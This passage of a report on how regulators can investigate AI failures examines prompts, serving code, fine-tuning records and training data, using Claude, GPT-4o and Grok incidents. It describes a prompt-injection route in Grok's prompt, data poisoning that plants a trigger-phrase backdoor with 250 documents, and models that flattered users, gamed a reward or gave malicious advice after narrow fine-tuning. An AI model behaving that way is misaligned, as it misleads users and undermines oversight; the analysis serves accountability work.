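Because the changes reached different users on different dates, together they looked like a general decline. The dates alone rule out many explanations. For example, someone who complained on March 10 can't have been affected by the bug or the new prompt line. Customers who used Anthropic's models through its API saw no decline, which suggested that the cause was in the product rather than the models' weights.

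The prompt line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks and seen no loss of quality. During the investigation, the company removed prompt lines one by one and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line. Anthropic does not give the number of tasks in that test, so readers can't judge how much of the drop could be due to chance. But the case shows that a developer can test a prompt change in good faith and still miss the damage because it ran the wrong tests.

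Anthropic says it now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's prompt, and that it has built tools to make these changes easier to review and audit. A regulator investigating a later failure of Claude Code could ask specifically for those test results.

### Why the text alone is not enough

An investigator needs the version of the system prompt that was live when the failure happened, which may differ from both the current version and the one in the company's files. The best source is the full model input in the interaction log. If no log survives, the investigator has to reconstruct the prompt from the change history and the records of when each version reached users.

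The approval record shows who proposed a change, who reviewed it, what tests they ran and what concerns they raised. If someone bypassed review, as in May 2025, there may be no approval record. The investigator then needs the list of people who had permission to edit the live prompt and the login records for the hours before the change.

Companies also use feature flags, switches that turn a feature on for only some users. Two people who ask the same question at the same time may therefore be using differently configured systems. Anthropic's engineers had trouble reproducing the Claude Code bug partly because of two unrelated experiments. One ran only inside the company, and the other changed how the product displayed the model's reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most sessions. An investigator who tests a system without matching the affected user's flags could likewise miss the failure.

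Part of a model's input is added only at the moment of use. In December 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that Grok's prompt began with the user's name, handle and location. An attacker could therefore plant instructions that worked only on users in one country, and a blank template of the prompt would not explain why only they were affected. Retrieved text is also added at the moment of use. A week after the July episode, xAI reported that the newer Grok 4, when asked for its surname, searched the web and picked up the "MechaHitler" meme. A search result had triggered output that resembled that of July 8.

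Finally, the investigator needs to know which model version received the prompt, because the same words can affect two models differently. Anthropic introduced its length limit while preparing for Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length, but the limit also applied to two older models. The company has since told its developers to apply model-specific changes only to the intended model.

### Testing a suspect line

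Suppose an insurer adds a line to its chatbot's prompt asking for "confident, final answers". Soon afterwards, the chatbot starts falsely telling customers that they can't appeal against a rejected claim. The investigator replays 200 logged questions about rejected claims, once with the new line and once without it, keeping the model version, settings and documents the same. The chatbot gives the false answer 60 times with the line and 4 times without it.

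The failure rates are 30% and 2%, a difference of 28 percentage points. To see how far chance could have moved that figure, the investigator calculates its standard error:

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 200 + 0.02 × 0.98 / 200) ≈ 0.034, or 3.4 percentage points

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 6.6 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 21 to 35 points. This formula treats the two sets of runs as independent, although they use the same questions. Allowing for the pairing would move each end of the interval by less than half a point in this case.

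The result is strong evidence that the line raises this model's failure rate on questions like these. It doesn't show that 30% of all customers got a false answer, especially if the investigator chose the questions from complaints. It also doesn't show that anybody at the insurer foresaw the effect, or that the line was live on the day in question, which only the deployment records can prove. The four failures without the line also need explaining. If they are typical, the chatbot would still mislead roughly 1% to 5% of people asking such questions after the insurer deleted the line.

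Removing one line at a time can mislead investigators when lines interact. If either of two lines is enough to cause the failure, removing just one changes little, so the test misses both. If the failure requires both lines, removing either one stops it, so each looks like the sole cause. Anthropic found that its length limit did harm "in combination with other prompt changes". With three suspect lines, as in Grok's July failure, there are eight possible combinations, so testing all of them on 200 questions takes 1,600 runs, which is still less work than almost any study of the weights.

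### How prompts mislead

A prompt may trigger a tendency that training created. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. OpenAI's models had begun to mention goblins far too often, especially for users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality, which had its own system prompt. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times the rate in other responses. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward signal used in training, although an investigator could reasonably have blamed the prompt and looked no further. The habit was also growing in responses without the prompt, and GPT-5.5, which launched without the Nerdy personality, still mentioned goblins more than its predecessor.

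The same doubt applies to Grok's July failure. Ian Bicking, a programmer quoted by Willison, called it "very credulous" to blame a prompt update, arguing that a prompt tweak could not push other models that far. He offered no test of this, and xAI's account of the trigger may well be right. But even if removing three lines stopped the posts, that would not explain why a few lines about tone were enough to produce praise for Hitler. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that the changes seemed to have encouraged Grok to reproduce toxic material from its training data. This is compatible with Lim's assurance that xAI had not altered the model, since the model could already have had that tendency.

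A published prompt may also differ from the one in use. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (November 2025) found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published no system prompts for their most capable systems. Anthropic did, but its published updates don't apply to its API, where the deployer usually writes the prompt and a regulator would need to ask the deployer for it.

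When a company says it has removed an instruction, a regulator still needs to check the live system. After Anthropic said it had removed the length limit from Claude Code, a Reddit user reported that the prompt still contained instructions to be brief, according to InfoQ (2026). The user built a workaround that improved the output, which InfoQ treats as support for Anthropic's diagnosis. But the workaround targeted five problems at once, so the improvement doesn't show which one mattered. The phrases the user quoted also differ from the line Anthropic said it had removed. Both accounts could be true if Anthropic deleted that line but left other requests for brevity in place. Comparing the full prompts from April 15, 17 and 21 would show whether it did.

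## Source code: where it settles the matter and where it cannot

Source code is the text that programmers write and computers run. It is the natural thing to request when ordinary software fails. For an AI system the request is ambiguous, because the developer of a large model maintains at least four bodies of code, and each can explain a different kind of failure.

### Four bodies of code

| Code | What it does | Failures it can explain |
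|---|---|---|
| Model architecture code | Defines how the layers of the network combine numbers | Faults that damage nearly every answer, such as losing the order of words in long inputs |
| Training code | Selects data, calculates rewards and adjusts the weights | A filter that let through data it should have removed; a reward with a mistake in its formula |
| Serving code | Loads the weights, sends each request to a server and picks the tokens | Garbled or erratic answers, especially if they reach only some users |
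| Scaffolding, including filters | Assembles the input, runs tools, blocks some inputs and outputs | An action without a required check; lost context; a malicious email that reached the model |

Architecture code rarely explains a failure, because mistakes in it tend to show up in tests before release. Training code matters more, but it runs before release, so it can't explain why a deployed system worked one day and failed the next. Serving code and scaffolding can explain a sudden failure, because companies change them constantly.

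In the invented housing association case, the check on new payees would be missing from the scaffolding. A developer could hand over only the architecture code and fairly describe it as "the model's source code", and the investigator would not learn that the check was missing.

### Three faults that made Claude worse

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain of worse answers, and by the end of the month the company had received enough complaints to investigate. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the worse answers to three overlapping faults in the systems that served the models.

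From August 5, the first fault sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change to how the company spread work among its servers made the fault far more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Their follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people were affected much more than average. The fault affected few requests made through Amazon's or Google's cloud, peaking at 0.18% at Amazon and less than 0.0004% at Google.

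The second fault was a wrong setting on servers that used Google's TPU chips, which went live on August 25. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an answer in English might contain a Thai greeting, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. Anthropic does not say what share of traffic this fault affected. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* preserves an earlier notice in which the company dated the problem with Opus 4.1 from 17:30 UTC on August 25 to 02:00 UTC on August 28, a period of 56.5 hours. Sonnet 4 had the fault until September 2.

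The third fault was in the compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions for the chips. The serving code picks each token from a list of the most likely candidates. Claude is too large for one chip, so many chips share this work. In December 2024 Anthropic noticed that the most likely token was sometimes missing from the list. Some calculations used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different tokens first. Engineers added a workaround.

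In late August 2025, Anthropic rewrote the code to fix the precision problem and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a deeper bug in a shortcut for quickly finding the most likely tokens. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, depending on factors such as how many requests the chips were handling together. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the outcome. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspects that it affected Opus 3 and Sonnet 4, though it never managed to reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4. It does not report what share of traffic the bug affected for any of the three models.

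Anthropic runs benchmarks and safety tests and releases changes to a small group first, but these checks missed the problems users were noticing because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The symptoms differed between platforms, and the company had no clear way to connect complaints with its recent changes. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately linked them to that day's routing change.

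An outside tester would have struggled too. At a misrouting rate of 0.8%, 100 unrelated requests in mid-August had about a 45% chance of including no misrouted requests.

Neither the weights nor the training data would have revealed any of the three faults. According to Willison, Anthropic has said that it does not change a model's weights after release without changing the version number. An investigator running an exact copy of the weights on other machines would have seen the model work correctly. Even Anthropic's demonstration of the third fault gave correct results on ordinary processors. The useful evidence was the dated record of changes to code and settings, which showed engineers what to undo.

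A regulator could use the same record to test another of Anthropic's statements, that it never reduces a model's quality because of demand or server load. Outsiders currently have only the company's word for that.

### A bug that passed code review

When users complained about Claude Code in spring 2026, Anthropic could immediately rule out its serving code. A bug in the scaffolding kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning.

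The programmers meant to save money by clearing old reasoning only once after a long break, but Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users saw it repeat itself and choose odd tools. The change had passed several human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

Anthropic later gave the faulty code changes to two of its models to review. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it also had the other code repositories it needed for context. Opus 4.6 did not find it. The bug came from how Claude Code, the API and the model's reasoning feature interacted, so the changed lines could easily have looked correct by themselves. A regulator with few engineers could also use a model as a reviewer, but one success on a change known to be faulty is not enough to estimate how often it would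 raise false alarms.

### Tendencies that no programmer wrote

Source code does not explain why Opus 4.7 is wordier than Opus 4.6. The difference came from training, so someone could read all 500,000 lines of Claude Code without learning that Opus 4.7 would write more.

Training code reveals more about the cause of a failure because it shows how the developer calculated rewards. But the reward often comes from a second learned model that scores the outputs. The code then shows that the developer used that model, but not how it scores outputs, which also depends on learned weights. Even if programmers wrote the reward formula by hand, its effect depended on the data and on which answers the model happened to produce during training.

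*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016), written before today's chatbots existed, argues that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a computer makes decisions fairly.

The argument that source code is insufficient starts with ordinary programs. Even experts often can't predict what a program will do by reading its code. The time of day can affect the result, and the same line of code can behave differently depending on the version of other software it relies on, as Anthropic's third fault later illustrated. In machine learning, the code shows how the system learns but not the rule it learned.

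Kroll and colleagues think other evidence can often replace source code. For example, before making any decisions, an agency could publish a cryptographic commitment to its rule, which fixes the rule without revealing it. The agency could later prove mathematically that it had applied that rule in every case, still keeping it secret. This would establish what they call procedural regularity, meaning that everyone faced the same rules, but they acknowledge that it would not show that the rules were good.

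The claim that code is insufficient holds completely for learned tendencies, but the claim that it is unnecessary holds less well after an incident. Kroll and colleagues want designers to build the means of proof into a system from the start, and they say that tools added later are much weaker. A developer that built none can't produce them after someone has been hurt. A commitment to a language model's weights would prove that everyone got the same model, but there would be nothing to check the model's conduct against, because nobody can write an exact specification of a good answer to every question. For faults like those of August 2025, an investigator needs at least some of the code and settings, because they contain the cause.

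A regulator can answer some questions without looking inside a system. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses a system's recorded inputs and outputs to find which features of an input best predict the answer. The paper applies it to a commercial language model that screened CVs, without access to the model's weights. A regulator could use such a method to show that rejections correlate with age, but not that age caused them, because a harmless feature can also predict the answer if it often accompanies the real reason.

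Kroll and colleagues also point out that choosing a system nobody can interpret, when an interpretable one was available, is itself a design decision. This applies to any developer who says its model cannot be interpreted, and the records of the decision are evidence even if the code is not.

### What older inquiries found beside the code

In some long investigations of conventional software, the code was available in principle, but much of the evidence still came from other records. From 2000 the British Post Office ran its branches on Horizon, an accounting system operated by Fujitsu. When a branch's accounts came up short, the Post Office held the person who ran the branch responsible. A group of these people sued, and in 2016 they asked for Fujitsu's "known error log". The Post Office's solicitors replied that such documents, "if they exist", were not relevant. In 2017 its barrister told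 the court that the log was a "complete red herring", and gave the example of a printer that had to be kicked.

*Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019) found that the two most important kinds of document in the case were the log and Fujitsu's incident tickets, known as PEAKs. Both sides' experts found bugs directly from the log's entries and the related tickets. Before the lawsuit, the Post Office had acknowledged two bugs. Its expert eventually accepted 11, and the claimants' expert counted 29, of which he thought 21 had a lasting effect on branch accounts. One bug had affected 88 branches over five years before anyone identified it.

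Fujitsu's predecessor had known for years that the code was poor. Computer Weekly reports that a taskforce examined the development of Horizon's point-of-sale software and concluded that whoever wrote it "had no understanding of elementary mathematics or the most basic rules of programming". This finding doesn't identify which branches lost money or when, but the tickets often did, because they recorded what a branch had reported.

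The experts agreed that these logs and tickets gave only a limited view. Some 5,000 more log entries emerged in October 2019, after the trial, although Fujitsu had earlier told the Post Office that it had not kept them. The IT expert later told the public inquiry that his team had read all the error logs they had but not all the tickets, because there were "too many documents, not enough time" (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2022). Fujitsu's tickets normally cited the log entry for the problem they described, so an investigator could start from an entry and pull only the tickets that cited it. Investigators can use an AI developer's issue tracker and internal incident reports in the same way.

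Two teams read much of the same Toyota code and reached different conclusions. After drivers reported cars that sped up by themselves, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, asked NASA in 2010 to examine the electronic throttle. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* describes four months of work, mainly on the 2005 Camry, in offices that Toyota controlled. There were more than 280,000 lines of code, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. The engineers met Toyota's staff every day and sent the company more than 100 requests, which colleagues in Japan worked on overnight. They ran several automated code checkers and found remarkably little overlap in the warnings.

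NHTSA's *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011) reported that NASA had found no flaw in the code that would cause unintended acceleration. Other evidence pointed to the drivers and the floor mats. Data recorders in the vehicles NHTSA inspected indicated that drivers had been pressing the accelerator and had braked late or not at all, except in one case of a trapped pedal.

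Barr disagreed in *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*. He was an expert witness in the lawsuit *Bookout v. Toyota*, and he and his team had access to the code for about 18 months in a secure room in Maryland. They found that one part of the software could stop running and leave the throttle open without any safety feature intervening, and tests on real cars confirmed this.

By Barr's account, NASA had missed some defects because of what Toyota told it. Toyota had said that the software used 41% of a critical area of memory, but Barr calculated 94%. NASA also believed that the main processor's memory had hardware protection against errors, but it had none. NASA never received the code for a second chip that monitored the main one, and Toyota didn't have a copy of that code either.

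Even with all that access, Barr could not say for certain which defect had caused the crash, because the software kept no record of its errors and restarting the car cleared the problem. He could show from the code how the throttle might have stuck open, and he inferred from witnesses and the lack of any mechanical fault that it probably had.

### Why laws ask for code anyway

Laws on AI still often mention source code. The EU AI Act, for example, lets market surveillance authorities obtain the source code of high-risk systems under certain conditions. This focus comes from ordinary software, where programmers write the rule that determines the decision and a reader can find it in the code. Kroll and colleagues observed that legal scholars had been calling for transparency in automated processing for 20 years, and that disclosing code was perhaps the most obvious way to provide it. According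 to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem*, the emphasis in governments' own use of AI has since moved away from disclosing code and data.

Critics think code was always the wrong thing to ask for. New (2018) argued that compulsory disclosure would do more harm than good, and that regulators should hold companies responsible for outcomes. Data & Society's *Transparency ≠ Accountability* cites Heartbleed, a flaw in security software that hundreds of thousands of web servers relied on. The flaw went unnoticed for two and a half years, even though anyone could read the code and thousands of experts worked with it.

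These are good arguments against publishing a whole codebase in the hope that somebody will spot a problem. But the people who read OpenSSL's code and missed Heartbleed had no symptom or date to start from. An investigator who wants to know why Thai characters began to appear in English answers on August 25 can look first at what the company deployed that day. A regulator that judges companies by outcomes alone also cannot tell whether a repair fixed the cause or only the examples that made the news.

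A more serious problem is that the term "source code" excludes weights and, read narrowly, also excludes system prompts, feature flags and server settings. Anthropic's second fault in 2025 was a wrong setting, so a developer with that fault could have disclosed every line of its programs without revealing the cause.

### How code misleads

Any large program contains bugs, and bad code is easy to mistake for the cause of a failure. Barr counted more than 80,000 violations of the car industry's coding rules in the Camry's software. A Toyota witness had testified that the issue is whether a given bug is "an important material bug". That is the right question, whatever the answer was in Toyota's case, so an investigator who finds a bug still has to test whether removing it stops the failure.

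Code that looks fine can also mislead, because the company may have been running a different version. Programmers often finish a change well before it reaches users. For example, Anthropic's engineers merged a change related to the third fault on August 11, about two weeks before the rewrite went live. The postmortem gives both August 25 and August 26 as the date of the rewrite, so even a careful public account may be too imprecise to match against a log.

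### What to request

A regulator rarely needs the whole repository, and receiving it would put more of the developer's trade secrets at risk. It is better to ask first for the commit history and build identifiers for the dates in question. A commit is a saved change to the code, with its author, time and description. A build identifier labels the exact version of a program, and the developer's deployment records should show which build was running on which servers, and when. The request should cover settings and feature flags as well as code, and should list the versions of outside software, including compilers. If the developer can rebuild the program from the stated code, comparing the hashes of the rebuilt program and the one on the servers will show whether the build identifier is correct.

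The first code a regulator obtains will sometimes point to earlier changes. The commit that removed Anthropic's workaround in August 2025 would have led an investigator back to December 2024, when engineers added it. The Claude Code bug could be understood only alongside code from other repositories, so the regulator should reserve the right to request whatever a suspect change depends on.

Suppose the housing association's log shows that build 4127 of the agent's software sent the £8,400 and had gone live the night before. The commit history lists 12 changes since build 4126, one of which removed the check on new payees. The investigator can ask for that change, the code it relies on and the reviewers' comments, and run both builds on the same invoice with a dummy payment system. If build 4126 also sends the money to the wrong account, removing the check did not cause the loss.

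## Fine-tuning records and training data: tracing where a behaviour came from

If neither the prompt nor the code explains a failure, the model probably learned the behaviour in training. The developer's fine-tuning records and pretraining data (often called the corpus) could show how.

Investigators should usually start with the fine-tuning records, because they are small and carry dates, and because developers use fine-tuning to shape the kind of behaviour that people complain about. Tülu 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, went through supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) with about 940,000 prompts, which an ordinary computer can search in minutes. A pretraining corpus can run to trillions of tokens. A developer can search that too, but it is very hard to show that a particular document caused a particular answer, because the model might have learned the same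 thing from thousands of others.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce this behaviour, and on Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

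OpenAI's first postmortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025), describes the training in more detail. For each update, OpenAI fine-tunes a pretrained model on ideal answers and then applies reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's own answers. Staff test many small changes to this process separately before combining them in one model.

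The April update combined several changes, including some involving user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also believes that the user feedback probably increased the flattery, because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

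For example, suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the users' signal scores them 0.3 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 90% of the total, the frank answer wins by 0.75 to 0.54. If it counts for only 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.66 to 0.60, even though the individual scores are the same. An investigator therefore needs a list of the reward signals and the weight the developer gave to each.

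OpenAI's tests before the release generally looked good. In A/B tests, which compare the reactions of a small group given the new version with those of other users, people seemed to like it. But these tests counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, as the new reward signal did, so they were poorly suited to catching a model that had become too eager to please. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, yet no test in the release process measured it. The company trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts, and later described this as the wrong call.

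The dates of the release and the rollback are good evidence that something in the update caused the flattery. They are not quite conclusive, because the prompt changed a day before the rollback and could account for some of the improvement. Running both versions of the model with the same prompt would remove that doubt.

OpenAI's explanation of which changes were responsible is still a hypothesis. The company called it an "early assessment" and wrote only that each change "may have played a part". It had seen memory worsen the flattery in some cases but had no evidence that this happened broadly. Neither postmortem reports a test in which the company retrained the model without the new reward signal.

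A regulator with the fine-tuning records could have gone further by asking OpenAI to test each change separately for flattery. OpenAI tests changes separately, so its files may well include a version of the model for each one. If the version with only the new reward signal flattered users, that change was enough by itself. If none of the single-change versions did, some combination of changes caused the flattery. With three changes there are eight possible combinations, and a company that had kept the old model, the three single-change versions and the final model would need only three more training runs to test them all. The real update had more than three changes, so there would have been more combinations to test.

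### A habit traced to one reward

OpenAI got closer to a cause when it investigated why its models mentioned goblins so often. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" by 52%. After noticing that the habit was concentrated in the Nerdy personality, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained either word with outputs for the same task that contained neither. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher. Because Codex compared answers to the same task, the higher scores can't be a result of some tasks inviting more mentions of these creatures.

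OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training the habit grew by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. OpenAI suspects that the habit also spread through data, because a model fine-tuned on an earlier model's outputs learns from them. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins, and suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause.

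OpenAI doesn't report retraining a model without the reward, so it's unclear how much of the habit came from the reward. But the evidence is much stronger than in the GPT-4o case, because the company had kept individual outputs and could compare their scores, which it couldn't have done with averages alone. A regulator should ask for the rollouts (the model's separate attempts during reinforcement learning) and the score that each reward signal gave to each one.

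The same records can show whether the reward signals had access to the model's chain of thought, which affects how far an investigator can trust the reasoning text in an interaction log. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that this happened by mistake in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and that it was at least the second such incident at Anthropic. If a regulator had asked only how Anthropic meant to train the model, an honest answer could have differed from how the model was actually trained.

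### From a behaviour to the examples behind it

Small groups of fine-tuning examples can have wide effects. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, studied Tülu 3 because its developer, Ai2, had published all its training data. The model sometimes claimed that Ai2 had made other companies' models. Only 220 of the 940,000 training prompts were about the model's own identity, but it learned the wrong general rule from them.

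To find such examples, Murray and colleagues had a language model write ten short descriptions of every prompt in the data and ten of every answer. Given an odd response, their tool finds the 1,000 answer descriptions that most resemble it, then counts the features the matching prompts share. Tülu 3 tended to produce unrequested code when a question used formal vocabulary. Formal, elaborate wording turned up 831 times in the 1,000 matches. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in the data, 85% of them in a single coding dataset.

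These are correlations, so the team also ran a causal test. About 250 examples had taught the model to reject false claims about inventions, such as that James Watt invented the airplane. After training, it also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. The team trained new models with different numbers of these false-claim examples. Models trained on fewer of them denied fewer true claims, and so did models also trained on examples in which the claim was true. All the models still rejected more than 90% of the false claims.

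A regulator should want evidence that the behaviour disappears when the model is retrained without the suspect data. Retraining only the fine-tuning stage costs a developer far less than retraining the whole model. However, the team's experiments left out most of the reinforcement learning, which can weaken or strengthen what a model learned earlier. Commercial models make similar mistakes. When asked whether 5+8=13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer, and only Anthropic has the data to find out why.

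### Searching the checkpoints

If nobody knows which data to suspect, saved checkpoints can narrow the search. Suppose a developer has 64 checkpoints from fine-tuning a health chatbot, which now sometimes tells people to stop taking prescribed medicine. The model did not do this before fine-tuning, and the last checkpoint does. If the tendency stays once it appears, the investigator can halve the range with each test:

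| Checkpoint tested | Tendency present? | Where it could have begun |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | No | 33 to 64 |
| 48 | Yes | 33 to 48 |
| 40 | No | 41 to 48 |
| 44 | Yes | 41 to 44 |
| 42 | Yes | 41 or 42 |
| 41 | No | 42 |

Six tests are enough because 2⁶ = 64. The investigator can now ask what data and rewards the developer used between checkpoints 41 and 42, a small part of the run.

Each test needs many runs because one missed failure sends the search into the wrong half, and later tests can't correct the mistake. If a checkpoint gives the dangerous advice in 3% of answers, 50 runs would miss it about 22% of the time, since 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22. With 150 runs, the chance of missing it falls to about 1%.

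The search can also go wrong if the tendency comes and goes. In experiments on planted behaviours, further training on clean data can weaken them. Suppose the chatbot learned the bad advice at checkpoint 10, lost it by checkpoint 30 and regained it at checkpoint 55. The search would probably lead to checkpoint 55 and miss the earlier episode. Testing every eighth checkpoint first would make this pattern much easier to notice, but it would take eight tests at the start instead of one.

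Some tendencies have no clear beginning. Mentions of goblins by OpenAI's models increased gradually, so the start date would depend on how many mentions the investigator counted as a problem. A behaviour can also appear long after the model trained on the data that made it possible, so the checkpoint search may date the behaviour but not its cause. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) points out that some data becomes useful to a model only after the model has learned other things.

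To retrain from checkpoint 41 without the suspect data, the developer needs the weights, the training code, the order of the data and the optimizer state. The optimizer state is a set of running values that the training software uses to calculate how far to adjust each weight. A preservation order that mentions only "checkpoints" could leave the regulator with models that it can test but cannot retrain faithfully.

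### Why the responsible data can be hard to recognise

Once investigators have narrowed the search to a batch of data, they may find no examples that resemble the failure, even if that batch caused it. In 2025 Jan Betley and others fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

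Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and found that training on bad advice in other fields had the same effect. They generated 6,000 questions on each of several subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned separate models on correct and incorrect answers. When a model fine-tuned only on the incorrect car maintenance answers was asked for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Models fine-tuned on the correct answers did not become misaligned.

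Searching that model's fine-tuning data for bank robbery would have turned up nothing useful, so an investigator looking into malicious behaviour should check whether the data is wrong on any subject. A deployer that fine-tunes a developer's model for one narrow purpose may also have changed the model's behaviour everywhere, so the deployer's data needs the same check.

The share of bad data matters too. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect examples, broad misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was bad, but the code had to be 75% bad to have even a mild effect. A few mistakes in a mostly good dataset are therefore a weak explanation for this kind of failure, unless a test shows otherwise.

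The team also found that training on 120 examples of secure code almost completely removed the misalignment from a model trained on insecure code. Training on good health advice removed most of it, but left the model more likely to write insecure code. These results are encouraging for developers, but they make investigation harder because a company could repair a model in a short training run and, unless it had kept the old checkpoint, no longer have a model that shows the failure. The repair might also remove the alarming answers without fixing the original fault.

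Data can also pass on a trait without containing any visible sign of it. Alex Cloud and others called this subliminal learning in 2025. They told a "teacher" model to love a certain animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They filtered out everything except the numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" model on them. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often named the teacher's.

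Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, using 10,000 lists of numbers per dataset. In one version, the target animal was the wolf. The student mentioned it in 8.9% of its answers before training and 50.4% afterwards, but only if it had the same system prompt as in training. With no system prompt, the figure was 12.9%. The effect occurred only with LoRA, a common method that needs less computing power and trains a small addition to the model while leaving the original weights alone. It disappeared when the team trained all of the student's weights. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is too fragile to pass on behaviour reliably.

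That makes it an unlikely explanation for most failures, but other work has found it in more settings. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that the effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model, but can occur between different models if the teacher answers a broad enough range of questions. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a trait can pass through scores alone. The student trained only on its own outputs, but picked up the hidden preference of a second model that ranked them. The researchers detected no transfer when the judge was built on a different model from the student.

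Reading the training data does not prevent a model from picking up traits from the model that produced it. According to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), existing ways of preventing this require the developer to know the trait in advance, so they are not much help to an investigator who doesn't know what to look for. The useful record shows which model wrote or scored the data, which version it was, and what system prompt it had at the time. If a strange behaviour matches a known habit of that model, the investigator has a theory to test.

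### How little it takes to poison a corpus

Poisoning means planting documents in training data so that a model learns something its developer did not intend. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the data, which would be impractical for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The team included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

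Researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each model's training data to make the model write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt and behave normally otherwise. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

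Gibberish is a fairly harmless goal, and today's leading models are much larger than 13 billion parameters. But the team found the same pattern when they fine-tuned the model Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that included a trigger. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data.

A regulator could easily miss so few documents in a sample. Suppose a corpus has a billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, and the developer provides a random million. Each document has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in the sample, so the chance that it contains at least one poisoned document is:

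1 − 0.999²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22, or 22%

The sample would need about 12 million documents to have a 95% chance of including one with the trigger phrase, and someone would still have to recognise it. If the failure has already happened and the interaction log contains the trigger, the developer can instead search the whole corpus for that phrase, which is a better method. The regulator doesn't need a copy of the corpus for this, but it does need some assurance that the developer searched all of it.

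### Data attribution and its limits

When there is no phrase to search for, investigators can try data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to an output. The most direct method would be to remove one example, train the model again and see what changes. For a billion documents that would take a billion training runs, so researchers use shortcuts. Some train models on random subsets of the data and work out which examples predict the behaviour. Others use influence functions, which estimate the effect from the finished model:

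influence of example *z* on output *q* = ∇L(*q*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*)

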